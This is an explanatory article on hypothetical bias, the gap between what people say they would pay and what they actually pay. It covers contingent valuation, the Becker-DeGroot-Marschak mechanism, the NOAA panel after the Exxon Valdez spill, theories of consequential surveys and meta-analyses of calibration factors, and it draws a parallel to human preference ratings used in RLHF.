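# Hypothetical bias: what imagined choices reveal about real preferences

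## Imagined choices, real choices and how the gap is measured

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they choose or pay when the choice takes effect. Economists have measured it since the 1970s because governments and courts sometimes need a money value for things that nobody sells, such as an unpolluted coast, and a survey is often the only way to get one. AI developers now depend on related answers, because they train models on the judgments of people who compare outputs they will never use.

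Suppose a researcher shows a coffee mug to 100 people and asks each of them, "Would you buy this mug at $10?" Everyone knows that no mug is for sale. Another 100 people, picked at random from the same crowd, hear the same question, but anyone who says yes pays $10 and takes a mug home. If 50 people say yes in the first group and 30 in the second, the gap is 20 people. Apart from chance, only the real sale can explain that gap.

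### From answers to a ratio

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would pay for a good. Someone whose willingness to pay for the mug is $8 should buy it at $6 but not at $10. The first group gave stated preferences, which people report in answer to a survey question. The second group gave revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from choices people carried out.

Contingent valuation is a survey method for valuing goods when researchers can't look at sales, as they could for a mug. These are often public goods with no market price. Researchers describe the good and an imagined way of paying for it, then ask people what they would pay. The Department of the Interior's *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1994), a notice of proposed federal rules, dates the first published contingent valuation study, on outdoor recreation, to 1963 and counts more than 1,400 papers, reports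 and books on the method by 1994.

Economists often express the gap as a calibration factor: the hypothetical value divided by the actual value. A factor of 1 means no bias. Getting a money value out of yes-or-no answers takes some work, because each answer shows only whether a person's willingness to pay lies above or below one price. The researcher therefore puts different prices to different random groups. Here is the mug again, with invented numbers:

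| Price | Say yes, no sale | Say yes, real sale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| $10 | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| $15 | 20% | 10% | 2.00 |
| $20 | 0% | 0% | – |

In the column without a sale, 80% of people would pay at least $5, 50% at least $10, and 20% at least $15. Each step adds $5, so average willingness to pay is at least 5 × (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20) = $7.50. With a real sale, it is at least 5 × (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10) = $5.00. The calibration factor is 7.50 / 5.00 = 1.5, or a bias of 50%. A researcher who trusted that factor could cut a new survey average from $30 to $20, but only by assuming that a factor found for mugs also holds for the new good.

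The ratio of yes answers in the table runs from 1.33 to 2.00 depending on the price, so a study that reports percentages at a single price does not yield a calibration factor. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues left out 13 studies for this reason. They also required each study to use the same method of asking for real and imagined payments. A well-known 1987 experiment used an auction for the real payments and an open question for the imagined ones, so its ratio could reflect the change of method as much as the change of stakes. Of 59 studies that reported both kinds of value, 28 met all the conditions. Their median factor was 1.35, but a few very large ratios pulled the mean up to 2.60.

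All such ratios rest on the assumption, which Murphy and colleagues state openly, that the amount people actually pay is an unbiased measure of what the good is worth to them. Whether this is true depends on how the researcher runs the sale.

### Two ways to make a choice real

A question or mechanism is incentive-compatible if a truthful answer is the respondent's best answer. The take-it-or-leave-it sale meets this condition. Suppose the mug is worth $8 to a buyer. She would lose $2 by saying yes at $10 and miss a gain of $2 by saying no at $6. She cannot change the price by pretending, so she does best to say yes when it is below $8 and no when it is above. But each sale reveals little about how much the buyer values the mug, since a yes at $6 is consistent with a value of $7 or $70.

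Asking for the exact figure and then charging it would not work. The same buyer would name $4 or $5 and hope to get the mug cheaply. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the temptation by separating the bid from the price:

1. The buyer writes down a bid, the most she says she would pay.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, from a range that does not depend on the bid.
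3. If the price is at or below the bid, she must buy the mug, and she pays the drawn price rather than her bid.
4. If the price is above the bid, there is no sale.

Suppose the mug is worth $8 to her and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $15. If she bids $12 instead of $8, the result changes only when the price lands between $8 and $12, and then she has to buy the mug for more than it is worth to her. At a price of $10, she loses $2. If she bids $5 instead, the result changes only when the price lands between $5 and $8, and then she misses the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to her. At a price of $6, she misses a gain of $2. No bid therefore does better than $8. The same reasoning holds for any value and any range of prices, as long as her bid has no influence on the price drawn.

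With prices spread evenly over $15, a bid that misses the true value by *d* dollars but stays within the range costs the buyer *d*²/30 on average. Overbidding by $4 costs about 53 cents, and a $1 miss costs about 3 cents. The procedure therefore gives people a good reason to avoid large errors but little reason to be exact.

If the experimenter keeps the wording but cancels the sale, the expected cost of every bid falls to zero, and an honest bid is no better than any other. Economic theory then predicts nothing about what people will write, unless they believe the answer may affect something they care about, in which case economists call the question consequential. The proof also assumes that the buyer has a figure of $8 in her head before anyone asks, which psychologists have given reasons to doubt.

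### How economists came to distrust imagined choices

Doubts about imagined choices are older than contingent valuation. In 1930 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to map one woman's tastes in clothing. He asked her to imagine a starting bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, and to say whether she preferred it to each of more than 200 other combinations. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, reports that an economist in the audience objected in 1932 that people's answers to questions can differ from their behaviour.

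W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman made the classic objection to imagined choices in 1942, writing that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". But they also expected experiments with real choices to be difficult. They imagined offering a child combinations of candy and ice cream that the child would have to eat. The experimenter would have to repeat each offer day after day to get a single usable observation, and the child's tastes would change before there were enough observations. They concluded that a satisfactory experiment of this kind was probably impossible, whether or not the food was real.

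Later experimenters kept the demand for real stakes but dropped the pessimism. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) credits the 1942 critique with a key role in establishing the rule that choices in economic experiments should have real consequences for participants, which was already dominant by the end of the 1950s. He also argues that the period influenced how economists measure the gap. Early experimenters mostly wanted averages, such as the typical price people would pay, so they tested whether hypothetical stakes shifted the average. Most experimenters today want to measure the effect of some change, and for that purpose the average can be misleading.

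Suppose people pay $5 for a plain mug and $7 for a handmade one when the sale is real, but say they would pay $6 for either when it is hypothetical. The average is $6 in both conditions, so the usual test shows no bias, even though the $2 effect of "handmade" has disappeared. This change in a treatment's effect when stakes become hypothetical is called interactive hypothetical bias. Fitzgerald argues that neither the change in the effect nor the change in the average can be worked out from the other.

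Direct comparisons of imagined and real payment for public goods began with Peter Bohm's experiment of 1972. Bohm asked people in Stockholm what they would pay to watch a new television programme. Some groups had to pay, under several charging rules, while another group answered a hypothetical question. In a study published in 1979, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein made a similar comparison using permits for the 1978 early goose season in the Horicon Zone of Wisconsin. They mailed some hunters real cheques that the hunters could keep only by giving up their permits, and asked others what they would do if they received such an offer. They had reason to doubt that hypothetical answers would match real choices, because a 1976 review of 150 studies had found the correlations between attitudes and behaviour too low for one to stand in for the other. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary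 of this study and its successors, the hypothetical values for hunting permits were consistently higher than the actual ones.

### The oil spill and the division by two

The dispute over method became a dispute over damages after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Lost catches and cancelled holidays have market prices, but many people who would never visit the Alaskan coast may still have cared that the oil had fouled it. Economists call what such people lose passive-use value. In another case in 1989, a federal appeals court ruled that damages could include such losses if they could be measured reliably. The *Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* set out to measure them for the spill.

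With about 100 million American households, an average survey answer of $20 implies damages of $2 billion, and $50 implies $5 billion. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write the rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it had to decide whether such answers should count. It appointed a six-member panel that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

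Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, were persuaded that hypothetical markets overstate willingness to pay for both private and public goods, but judged that a careful survey could be reliable enough to serve as "the starting point of a judicial process". Among many other things, such a survey needed in-person interviews where possible, reminders that money spent on the coast could not be spent elsewhere, and a question that asked respondents to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost to their household. The panel distrusted open questions about the most a person would pay, because people could name a huge figure just to make a point, without having to pay it. In a vote at a fixed price, someone who would not pay that price has no strategic reason to say yes, though the panel added that they might still do so to please the interviewer.

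The panel was cautious about correcting survey answers afterwards. It wrote that no "automatic or mechanical calibration of responses seems to be possible", and preferred to design surveys to err towards low estimates and leave the remaining questions to judges and juries. But it hoped that comparisons with real referendums might one day support a correction.

The well-known rule of dividing by two therefore came from NOAA rather than the panel. NOAA's proposed regulations of January 1994 included a calibration requirement, which the Department of the Interior discussed that May when it considered adopting similar standards. Murphy and colleagues write of "NOAA's calibration factor of two". In August 1995 NOAA (1995) announced a replacement for these regulations that put more weight on restoring the damaged resources, and its general counsel said the purpose of an assessment was not to "total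 up economic damages". Copple (1995), in *NOAA's Latest Attempt at Natural Resource Damages Regulation*, concluded that the agency had sidestepped the dispute over valuation methods. A single divisor was hard to defend because the ratio varies with the good and with how the question is asked, as it does even between the rows of the mug table.

### Comparisons that train AI models

A developer who wants a language model to give better answers faces a similar problem, because "better" often has no market price and no answer key. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people's recorded judgments favour. The developer has a model produce two outputs for the same prompt and pays a rater to say which is better. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's 2026 course, uses two short poems about an optimistic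 goldfish as an example. Many such verdicts make up the preference data. As Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the developer then combines the verdicts where several raters judged the same outputs, uses them to train a reward model that can score any new output, and adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

The step from verdicts to scores usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

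P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead gives it 0.73, and a three-point lead gives it 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If raters merely overrated every output by the same amount, the way survey respondents overstate what they would pay, the error would cancel. Arrow and colleagues noted something similar in market research, where surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand. But the error doesn't cancel if the absence of stakes changes what raters attend to. A rater who will never act on a piece of advice may give more weight to a confident tone, and less to whether the advice works, than a person who has to follow it. That error affects the difference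 between the scores, as in the case of the handmade mug.

Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. Where a program can check a mathematical answer or test code, they can reward correct results directly, and they also build comparisons automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution with a wrong one. Other AI models supply some of the feedback. Lambert sees the role of human preferences in questions with no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. They remain important there. In June 2026 Coyne still called RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals, while noting the growth of related methods that train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The exact share of human judgments at the leading laboratories is unknown, since few developers publish their preference data or how they gathered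 it. Spending gives some idea of the demand. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public site for side-by-side comparisons, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

Raters do have their pay at stake. A developer may test them against answers it has already settled on, measure how often they agree with one another, or drop those whose judgments look odd. These checks reward a rater for matching the developer or the other raters. None of them makes the rater live with output A or output B, so in that respect the rater is in the same position as the first group was with the mug. A buyer who bids $12 for a mug worth $8 to her risks overpaying, whereas if a rater picks the worse of two answers, the consequences fall on whoever later relies on the model. Training AI models therefore raises the same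 problem that economists met with mugs, goose permits and oil spills, which is how to interpret a judgment when the person making it doesn't bear the consequences.

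## When a survey answer should be truthful, according to economic theory

In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves published a theory of how people answer consequential survey questions. A question is consequential if respondents think their answers may influence what a government or firm does, and also care about what it does. For example, a town's survey about a new tax can be consequential even though no money changes hands, because residents may expect the council to read the results.

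Carson and Groves made an earlier version of this argument with Mark Machina in *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In their example, a non-smoker is asked about a new low-nicotine cigarette. The tobacco company may well act on the answers, but the non-smoker doesn't care what it does. Surveys about tax-funded public programmes rarely have this problem, because even people with no interest in the programme care how much tax they pay.

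If either condition fails, respondents have no economic incentive to answer truthfully. Some defenders of surveys had argued that people with no reason to lie will tell the truth. Carson, Groves and Machina replied that this may be true, but that economic theory gives no grounds for believing or denying it.

Most experiments on hypothetical bias follow the design of the mug example, so participants in the imagined sale know that nothing will happen. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) call such comparisons "completely useless" for learning how people answer consequential questions. Their objection does limit what a court can infer from a mug experiment about an oil spill survey, provided the people surveyed thought the government would use the survey. But the gap in the mug experiment is still real, and it matters wherever people give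 judgments without expecting to be affected by them, as AI raters may.

### One vote and one compulsory payment

Suppose a town's yes-or-no survey asks residents whether it should clean up a lake and charge every household a one-time tax of $40. One resident would pay up to $60 for a clean lake, so the cleanup would leave her $20 better off.

Her answer matters only if it tips the decision. If the town would clean the lake whatever she says, or would leave it dirty whatever she says, then yes and no lead to the same result. Let p be the probability that her answer tips the decision, U₁ her utility with the clean lake and the tax, and U₀ her utility with neither. Then

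gain from answering yes rather than no = p × (U₁ − U₀)

With utility measured in dollars, the gain for her and for a neighbour who values the lake at only $30 is:

| Chance that the answer tips the decision | Lake worth $60 | Lake worth $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$10.00 | −$5.00 |
| 0.01 | +$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 |

A smaller p shrinks the gain or loss but cannot change its sign. As long as p is above zero, the resident does best by saying yes and her neighbour does best by saying no, and both answers are truthful. When p is zero, neither has a reason to prefer one answer to the other.

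Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, prove that voting truthfully is in a respondent's best interest under four conditions. The conditions are that respondents care about the outcome, the authority can make them pay, each respondent votes yes or no on a single project, and more yes votes never make the project less likely and sometimes make it more likely. The proof doesn't require respondents to know how others will vote.

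Theorists had long known that voting truthfully is the best strategy in a binding majority vote. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) shows that this result also holds for a survey that the government treats as advice, as long as support makes the government more likely to act. The result still holds if the government responds to the degree of support rather than to a fixed threshold, consults the survey only some of the time, or asks a random sample instead of the whole electorate. Each change may reduce p, the probability that the survey influences the decision, but none reduces it to zero. A later paper, *Consequentiality*, by Carson, Groves and List, relaxed the usual assumption that respondents maximise expected utility.

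The theory identifies the better answer but doesn't predict how hard people will think before giving it. In a large city, p might be one in 10,000, so the resident's $20 would give her an expected gain of only a fifth of a cent from answering honestly. To allow for this, Carson and colleagues describe a variant in which people take less care as p falls, so their answers become more erratic even though the best answer stays the same.

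### What the respondent has to believe

The resident also has to believe the offer. If she expects the town to overspend and charge her $80, she will say no, even though the lake is worth $60 to her. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe such an answer as a truthful response to a different proposal. A researcher who doesn't know what she expects will wrongly conclude that she values the lake at less than $40. Even if she expects to pay $40 on average, she may say no if she is cautious and the possible bills vary widely, because she has to commit before she knows the cost.

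A respondent must also believe that her answer affects only whether the proposal goes ahead. In some American school districts, a board whose spending plan is voted down may then propose only a smaller one. A voter who likes the original plan better than no plan may still vote against it, hoping for a cheaper version that he likes even more. If a resident is certain that a majority has already formed, she thinks her answer has no chance of changing the result. Vossler and colleagues point out that she then has no incentive to be truthful, even if she is wrong about the majority.

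John Horowitz, an economist who discussed the theory at the EPA workshop, found that respondents can have a reason to lie when researchers quote different prices to different people, as in the mug example, and use their votes to estimate average willingness to pay. Suppose a respondent values a programme at $24, knows that it would really cost $20 per household, and is quoted $28 in the survey. An honest no would lower the estimated average and might lead the agency to reject a programme he wants, so he does better to say yes. Horowitz's remedy is for the agency to use only the answers given at the true cost and check whether at least half are yes. That restores the incentive to be truthful, but the agency no longer learns the average, which it would need to calculate total damages.

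### Formats that reward a false answer

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no question with more than two possible answers can make answering truthfully the best strategy for every set of preferences. Having only two answers doesn't guarantee this either. The table shows what Carson, Groves and Machina's reasoning implies for other common questions.

| Question | Tempting answer | Effect on the estimated value |
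|---|---|---|
| Would you donate $50 to provide this public good? | Yes, then give little | Too high |
| Would you buy this new product at $50? | Yes, if you might ever want it | Too high |
| Would you still buy this existing product if the price rose? | No, to keep the price down | Too low |
| What is the most you would pay for this programme? | Zero, if it is worth less to you than you expect it to cost | Usually too low |
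| Which of these several programmes do you prefer? | The best one with a chance of winning | Depends on what others are likely to choose |
| Would you pay this second price for the same programme? | Often no | Too low |

Suppose a charity asks people whether they would give $50 to restore a wetland. Saying yes doesn't oblige them to pay, and it makes a fundraising drive more likely. Once the drive begins, they can keep their money and hope that others will pay. The survey therefore overstates what the wetland is worth to them, while the donations understate it. If the wetland is worth $30 to the average person, the survey average might be $45 and the average donation $10. Dividing the first by the second gives a calibration factor of 4.5, although the survey was only 50% too high. The usual assumption that actual payments measure true value is therefore hard to defend for donations.

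Carson, Groves and Machina argue that a new private good is one of the worst cases for getting truthful survey answers. A yes encourages the firm to make the product, and the respondent can still decide not to buy it. This gives respondents a reason to say yes at almost any price at which they might want the product. Economists had often assumed that familiar private goods were the easiest test for surveys, and that a method that failed with mugs would surely fail with wilderness.

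The theory predicts the opposite error for a product that will be on sale anyway, because customers can then gain by pretending to be more sensitive to price than they are. According to Carson and Groves, marketing surveys overpredict purchases of new products, and for existing products they make customers look more price-sensitive than they are in shops. This is good evidence for the theory, since a general habit of saying yes would explain only the overprediction.

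Respondents again do best to answer truthfully when they will have to live with the result. Carson, Groves and Machina imagine a bar owner who asks customers whether to replace the only draught beer, a domestic brand at $1, with an import at $2. The bar will serve only one of the two, so customers should name the one they prefer. But the owner can't tell from their answers how many glasses they would buy.

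The theory makes less precise predictions about open questions, which ask people to write down an amount. A resident who values the lake at less than the expected tax should write zero, because any higher figure strengthens the case for a programme that would leave her worse off. A resident who values it at more than the tax may write a huge sum if he thinks the tax is fixed and the town will add up the answers. If he suspects that the town will charge people according to what they write, he should write something closer to the expected cost. The theory fits the many zeros in such surveys and their lower averages compared with yes/no votes. But it could also have explained high averages by assuming different beliefs, so these results are weaker evidence for the theory than the two opposite errors in marketing.

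When a town will build only one of several projects, respondents have the same problem as voters in a three-candidate election. Someone who prefers C to A and A to B, but thinks C has no chance, should choose A. If the town will build all but one of the projects, she should choose C, because the only thing she can lose is her favourite. If the town will build only the most popular project, she should also choose C when she has no idea what the others will choose.

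Asking about a second price can lead respondents to answer untruthfully because they draw conclusions from the change in price. If a resident has agreed to pay $40 and then hears $60, she may reason that the town can do the job for $40, and say no even if the lake is worth $70 to her. If she refused $40 and then hears $20, she may refuse again, hoping for $10. Researchers find that estimates of willingness to pay are lower when based on both answers than when based on the first alone.

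### When a series of votes stays truthful

Many surveys now ask each person a dozen or more questions, because single votes reveal so little. Vossler and colleagues studied a series of yes/no votes, each on one project against no project, in which respondents know all the questions in advance. They found truthful voting to be a best response if:

1. respondents care about the outcome;
2. the authority can make them pay;
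3. it will carry out at most one policy;
4. a yes to a project never lowers the chance of the matching policy and sometimes raises it;
5. each vote affects only one policy, and votes on only one project affect that policy;
6. each project matches one possible policy exactly, in its features and its cost.

Together, these conditions make the series a set of separate votes like the one on the lake. They can fail if the town might clean two lakes, because the value of cleaning the second may depend on whether the town cleans the first. A family with one clean lake nearby may not want to pay for another. They can also fail if the town pools all the answers to estimate what people will pay per kilometre of clean shore, because a yes to a cheap project may then help bring about an expensive one.

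An experimenter can keep the votes separate by drawing one question at random and ignoring the others. Carson and Groves doubt that this would work in an ordinary survey, because respondents may not believe that an agency would throw away information it had paid for. Vossler and colleagues also think respondents are unlikely to expect each project to match one policy. They proved that their six conditions are sufficient for truthful answers, but not that they are necessary. A survey that doesn't meet all six may still get truthful answers, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect them.

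### What might fill the gap when nothing is at stake

When p is zero, the theory allows any answer, but in experiments people mostly give answers that are too high. Carson and Groves accept that this may be a regular pattern, but say that without a theory it is unclear why it exists. They suspect that many participants do not believe the experimenter. Someone is paying for the study, so a participant may think a yes will lead to a real offer later. If that is the whole explanation, the gap should disappear once people are convinced no offer will follow.

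One psychological explanation is that people seek social approval and may say yes to please an interviewer, as Arrow and colleagues warned. If so, the gap between hypothetical and real choices should shrink when nobody can see the answer, and people should understate their interest in things they are embarrassed to want.

Self-image could have a similar effect without any audience. Julie Hewitt, an economist at the EPA, compared survey answers to the resolutions people make to do good deeds and give up bad habits. A respondent might promise money out of a raise she intends to work hard for. If so, an anonymous form would not remove the gap, and the gap should be larger for causes people admire than for mugs.

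Yea-saying is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. To detect it, a researcher can reverse the wording and ask, "Would you rather keep your $40 than have the lake cleaned?" Yea-sayers would appear to value the lake less, whereas people who want approval or a good opinion of themselves would still support the cleanup.

People may also be unsure what a good is worth to them and answer at random. Suppose one respondent in five does this and the rest are truthful. At a high price that only 10% would really pay, 18% will say yes. At a low price that 90% would pay, 82% will say yes. If that one in five always said yes instead, the figures would be 28% and 92%. Random answers raise the share of yes answers at high prices and lower it at low prices, while yea-saying raises it at both.

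Finally, respondents may forget that paying would leave them with less money for other things. The gap should then grow as the price takes up more of their income, and shrink when they work out what they would have to give up. Some surveys include a script that asks people to make sure they could really pay. Carson and Groves expect such a script to lower what people say they would pay, but warn that it draws attention to the cost without doing the same for the benefits. Lower answers therefore don't prove that the script has removed an error.

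These explanations are hard to separate in practice. Asking people how sure they are may not reliably identify the uncertain ones. Carson and Groves cite an experiment in which the question itself produced apparent uncertainty where there was none. Vossler and Zawojska (2020), in *Behavioral Drivers or Economic Incentives*, add that earlier research on psychological causes did not precisely control economic incentives. An anonymous form, for instance, removes the audience but may also make people doubt that anyone will use their answers.

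### Whether there is a preference to report

Like the proof about bidding for a mug, the derivation for the lake assumes that the resident already has a value in mind. Vossler and colleagues state that respondents must be able to assign a utility to every possible policy. In a laboratory, the experimenter can supply that value by telling a participant that the "good" will pay her $7 and cost her $5. Poe and Vossler combined four studies of this kind and found that 556 of 603 votes, or 92.2%, matched the assigned values. Most errors occurred when the value and cost were close. So people can usually follow the incentive when they have a value in mind, but the studies could not show whether people have such a value for a lake.

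Horowitz tells of a student who said his answer would depend on the day, because on some days he felt rich and on others poor. His professor replied that a random sample would contain the right mix of both moods. The student objected that he wanted to make such decisions only when he felt rich.

At the same workshop, the psychologist John Payne reported a more direct test. Payne, David Schkade and colleagues asked people what they would pay for each of five environmental programmes, in random order. According to economic theory, people may value a programme less after committing money to earlier ones, but their total for all five should be about the same in any order. In the study, the total varied with the order. People who began with preventing oil spills, the most highly valued programme, offered much more for clean air, birds and salmon than people who began with reintroducing the red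 wolf, the least valued. Payne argued that respondents had constructed their answers on the spot, judging later programmes against the first one. But preventing oil spills consistently ranked highest, whichever measure the researchers used.

The theory's defenders can reply in part that Payne's team asked open questions, which the theory doesn't predict people will answer truthfully. Carson also pointed out that order affects the values people put on ordinary market goods. But Horowitz noted that nobody in the study had paid for or received anything, so the earlier programmes had not used up anyone's budget.

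An experiment that Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes published in 1997 is harder to explain by incentives. As Carson and Groves describe it, half the respondents chose an amount from a card that listed amounts from low to high, and the other half from one that listed them from high to low. The order affected the answers, although it gave nobody a new reason to misreport. Carson and Groves call this a "pure psychological anchoring effect" and suggest that one of the cards may have broken the normal conventions of conversation.

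They do not claim their theory is immune to such findings. They argue that if preferences are this easy to move, market data are affected as much as consequential surveys, so the findings are no reason to distrust surveys in particular. This is a fair defence of surveys relative to markets, but it does not support the assumption that people have settled preferences. If people have no fixed value for the lake, making the question consequential gives them a reason to answer carefully, but their answer may still depend on how the question is asked.

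## How large the gap is when the same good is offered both ways

Economic theory does not predict how people answer questions that have no consequences, so only experiments can show how large the gap is. The simplest experiments follow the design of the mug example. Some found no detectable gap, and in the most extreme, people said they would pay 25 times what they actually paid.

### Strawberries, juicers and a bitter drink

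Coursey, Brookshire and colleagues (1986), in *Experimental Methods for Assessing Environmental Benefits*, describe a door-to-door strawberry sale in Laramie, Wyoming. On the first two days, three teams offered strawberries to 72 households at one of six prices between $0.60 and $1.60 a pint. On the next two days, they visited 72 other households, said they were doing market research, and asked each household to "suppose" that strawberries were selling at one of the same prices. The teams quoted each price to 12 households in each group, and both groups had the same mix of richer and poorer districts. Buyers in the real sale got their money back and kept the strawberries, but they learned about the refund only after paying.

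In 1987, Mark Dickie, Ann Fisher and Shelby Gerking published a comparison of real and imagined sales of strawberries. In the real sale, 42% of households bought at least one pint, while 53% of those in the imagined sale said they would. After allowing for differences in income, age and other characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how many pints people wanted at each price. Reviewers have since cited the study as a case in which survey answers matched purchases.

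The study did not detect a gap between real and imagined sales, but it was too small to rule out a large one. With 72 households in each group, the difference of 11 percentage points has a standard error of about eight points, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −5 to 27 points. Predicted spending was 58% higher in the imagined sale. Murphy and colleagues note that Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström, who later re-examined the data, also put the average excess at 58%. Excluding the real sales of one team, which had sold unusually few strawberries, reduced the difference to 13%.

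Harrison and Rutström had already published a well-known experiment with Ronald Cummings in 1995. They asked people whether they would buy a good at a fixed price, and compared real with imagined sales of three private goods, including an electric juicer offered to members of a church group. People overstated their willingness to buy when no money changed hands. Some economists had hoped they would answer truthfully even then, because this kind of question gives people a reason to be truthful in a real sale.

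Coursey and colleagues also tested a good that no shop sells, the chance to avoid a bitter taste. Participants first heard a description of sucrose octa-acetate, a harmless but very unpleasant substance, and said what they would pay to avoid tasting a one-ounce cup of it for 20 seconds. They answered again after tasting a few drops, then bid real money in a series of auctions. Their imagined payments were statistically similar to their final bids.

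Other participants said how much they would want to be paid to taste the liquid. When the question was hypothetical, they asked for far more than the first group would pay to avoid tasting it. Over repeated auctions, they asked for less, until the difference between the two amounts was no longer statistically significant.

In another version, either everyone in a group tasted the liquid or nobody did, which made avoiding it a public good. People now said they would pay more to avoid it than they finally bid, although their final bids matched those in the private version. This suggests that people overstate more when a group shares the benefit. However, the imagined answers came from direct questions and the real ones from auctions with practice rounds, so they differed in method as well as in whether the stakes were real.

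### Why the mean and the median disagree

In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet published an influential meta-analysis of hypothetical bias, which statistically combined 58 estimates from 29 studies. They found that the bias was smaller for private goods than for public ones, and smaller when people paid to get something than when they asked for money to give it up.

Murphy and colleagues checked how far these findings depended on individual studies. The second finding was based on only eight estimates of what people would accept to give something up. Two of these came from the 1987 experiment that had mixed an auction with an open question, and their calibration factors were at least 17 times the average of the others. The finding on private goods held in all their checks.

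Their own 28 studies supplied 83 calibration factors, which range from 0.76 to 25.08 and have the median of 1.35 and mean of 2.60 given earlier. Half the factors lie between 0.85 and 1.50, and 70% are below 2. The ten largest average 10.3, compared with 1.54 for the other 73, so those ten account for almost half of the sum used to calculate the mean.

Ratios tend to produce this pattern because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. If people say $2.50 and pay $0.10, the factor is 25. If they say $0.10 and pay $2.50, it is 0.04. The two errors are equal and opposite, but their average factor is about 12.5 rather than 1. The median is therefore a better guide to a typical study. Someone planning a new survey still has reason to worry about the large factors, which make up about one in eight of the estimates. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in them and warned against dismissing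 them as outliers.

The best predictor they found was the size of the stated amount. Their simplest equation, with H for the hypothetical value and A for the actual value in dollars, is

ln A = 0.199 + 0.498 ln H + 0.046 (ln H)²

People who say they would pay $7.18, the median stated value, are predicted to pay $3.89, overstating by a factor of 1.84. At the mean stated value of $26.55, the predicted factor is 2.59.

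Elsewhere Murphy and colleagues give lower predictions that do not follow from the equation. They put the factor at about 1 for a stated value of $10, 1.50 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50, while the equation gives about 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7. A factor of 1 at $10 is also hard to reconcile with their own prediction of 1.84 at $7.18. The factor rises with the stated value in both sets of predictions. They concluded that hypothetical bias may not be a major problem for small amounts, but it is doubtful that answers around $10 need no correction.

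Even the rise may be partly an artefact. If a group happens to give unusually high hypothetical answers, both its stated value and its calibration factor go up, so chance alone can make the two move together. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, instead measured a product's value by what people really paid. They found that the bias rose by only about 2% for each additional $100, and the evidence for this effect was weak.

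One review covered only private goods and services, with 115 estimates from 77 studies. The average bias was 21%, much lower than the averages in other reviews. One reason is that the review averaged the logarithms of the ratios between stated and actual payments, which treats overstatement and understatement alike and gives very large ratios less influence. It also left out two extreme estimates, including one in which people said they would pay $109 on average but paid $12. In 16 of the 115 estimates, people paid more than they had said they would.

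Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 estimates from 87 studies, split almost evenly between private and public goods. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay was 2.11, and the median was 1.41. More than a third of the estimates came from surveys that had tried to reduce the bias, for instance by warning people about it. Among the other 291, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58, so a survey without such precautions typically overstates willingness to pay by about 60%.

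### What makes the gap larger or smaller

*Hypothetical bias* (Foster and Burrows, 2017), another large review, updated the earlier work and added measures of whether a good was familiar and whether people valued it without using it. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) screened more than 500 articles and included 131 studies. The table shows how the bias varied with the type of good, the participants and the question. "Unclear" means that the reviewers found no statistically reliable difference.

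| Review | Studies (estimates) | Bias for private goods | Bias among students | Bias with choice formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 (58) | Smaller | – | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 (83) | Smaller in some models | Larger | Smaller |
| Foster and Burrows | 78 (432) | Larger | Unclear | Unclear |
| Penn and Hu | 131 (908) | Smaller | Unclear | Smaller |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 (115) | Private goods only | Smaller | Larger |
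| Atozou and colleagues | 87 (462) | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly unclear |

None of the three patterns holds in every review. The one for type of good is the most surprising, because many economists expected people to exaggerate more about public goods. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median factor was 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods. A tenth of the factors were above 4.02 for public goods, compared with 3.69 for private goods.

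The form of the question may matter more than whether a good is public. Atozou and colleagues looked at formats that would reward truthful answers if the payment were real, such as referendums and certain auctions. For public goods, the factor was about a quarter lower with these formats than with others. For private goods, it was higher, perhaps because auction rules confuse people when nothing is for sale. A review that combines the two kinds of goods could miss both effects.

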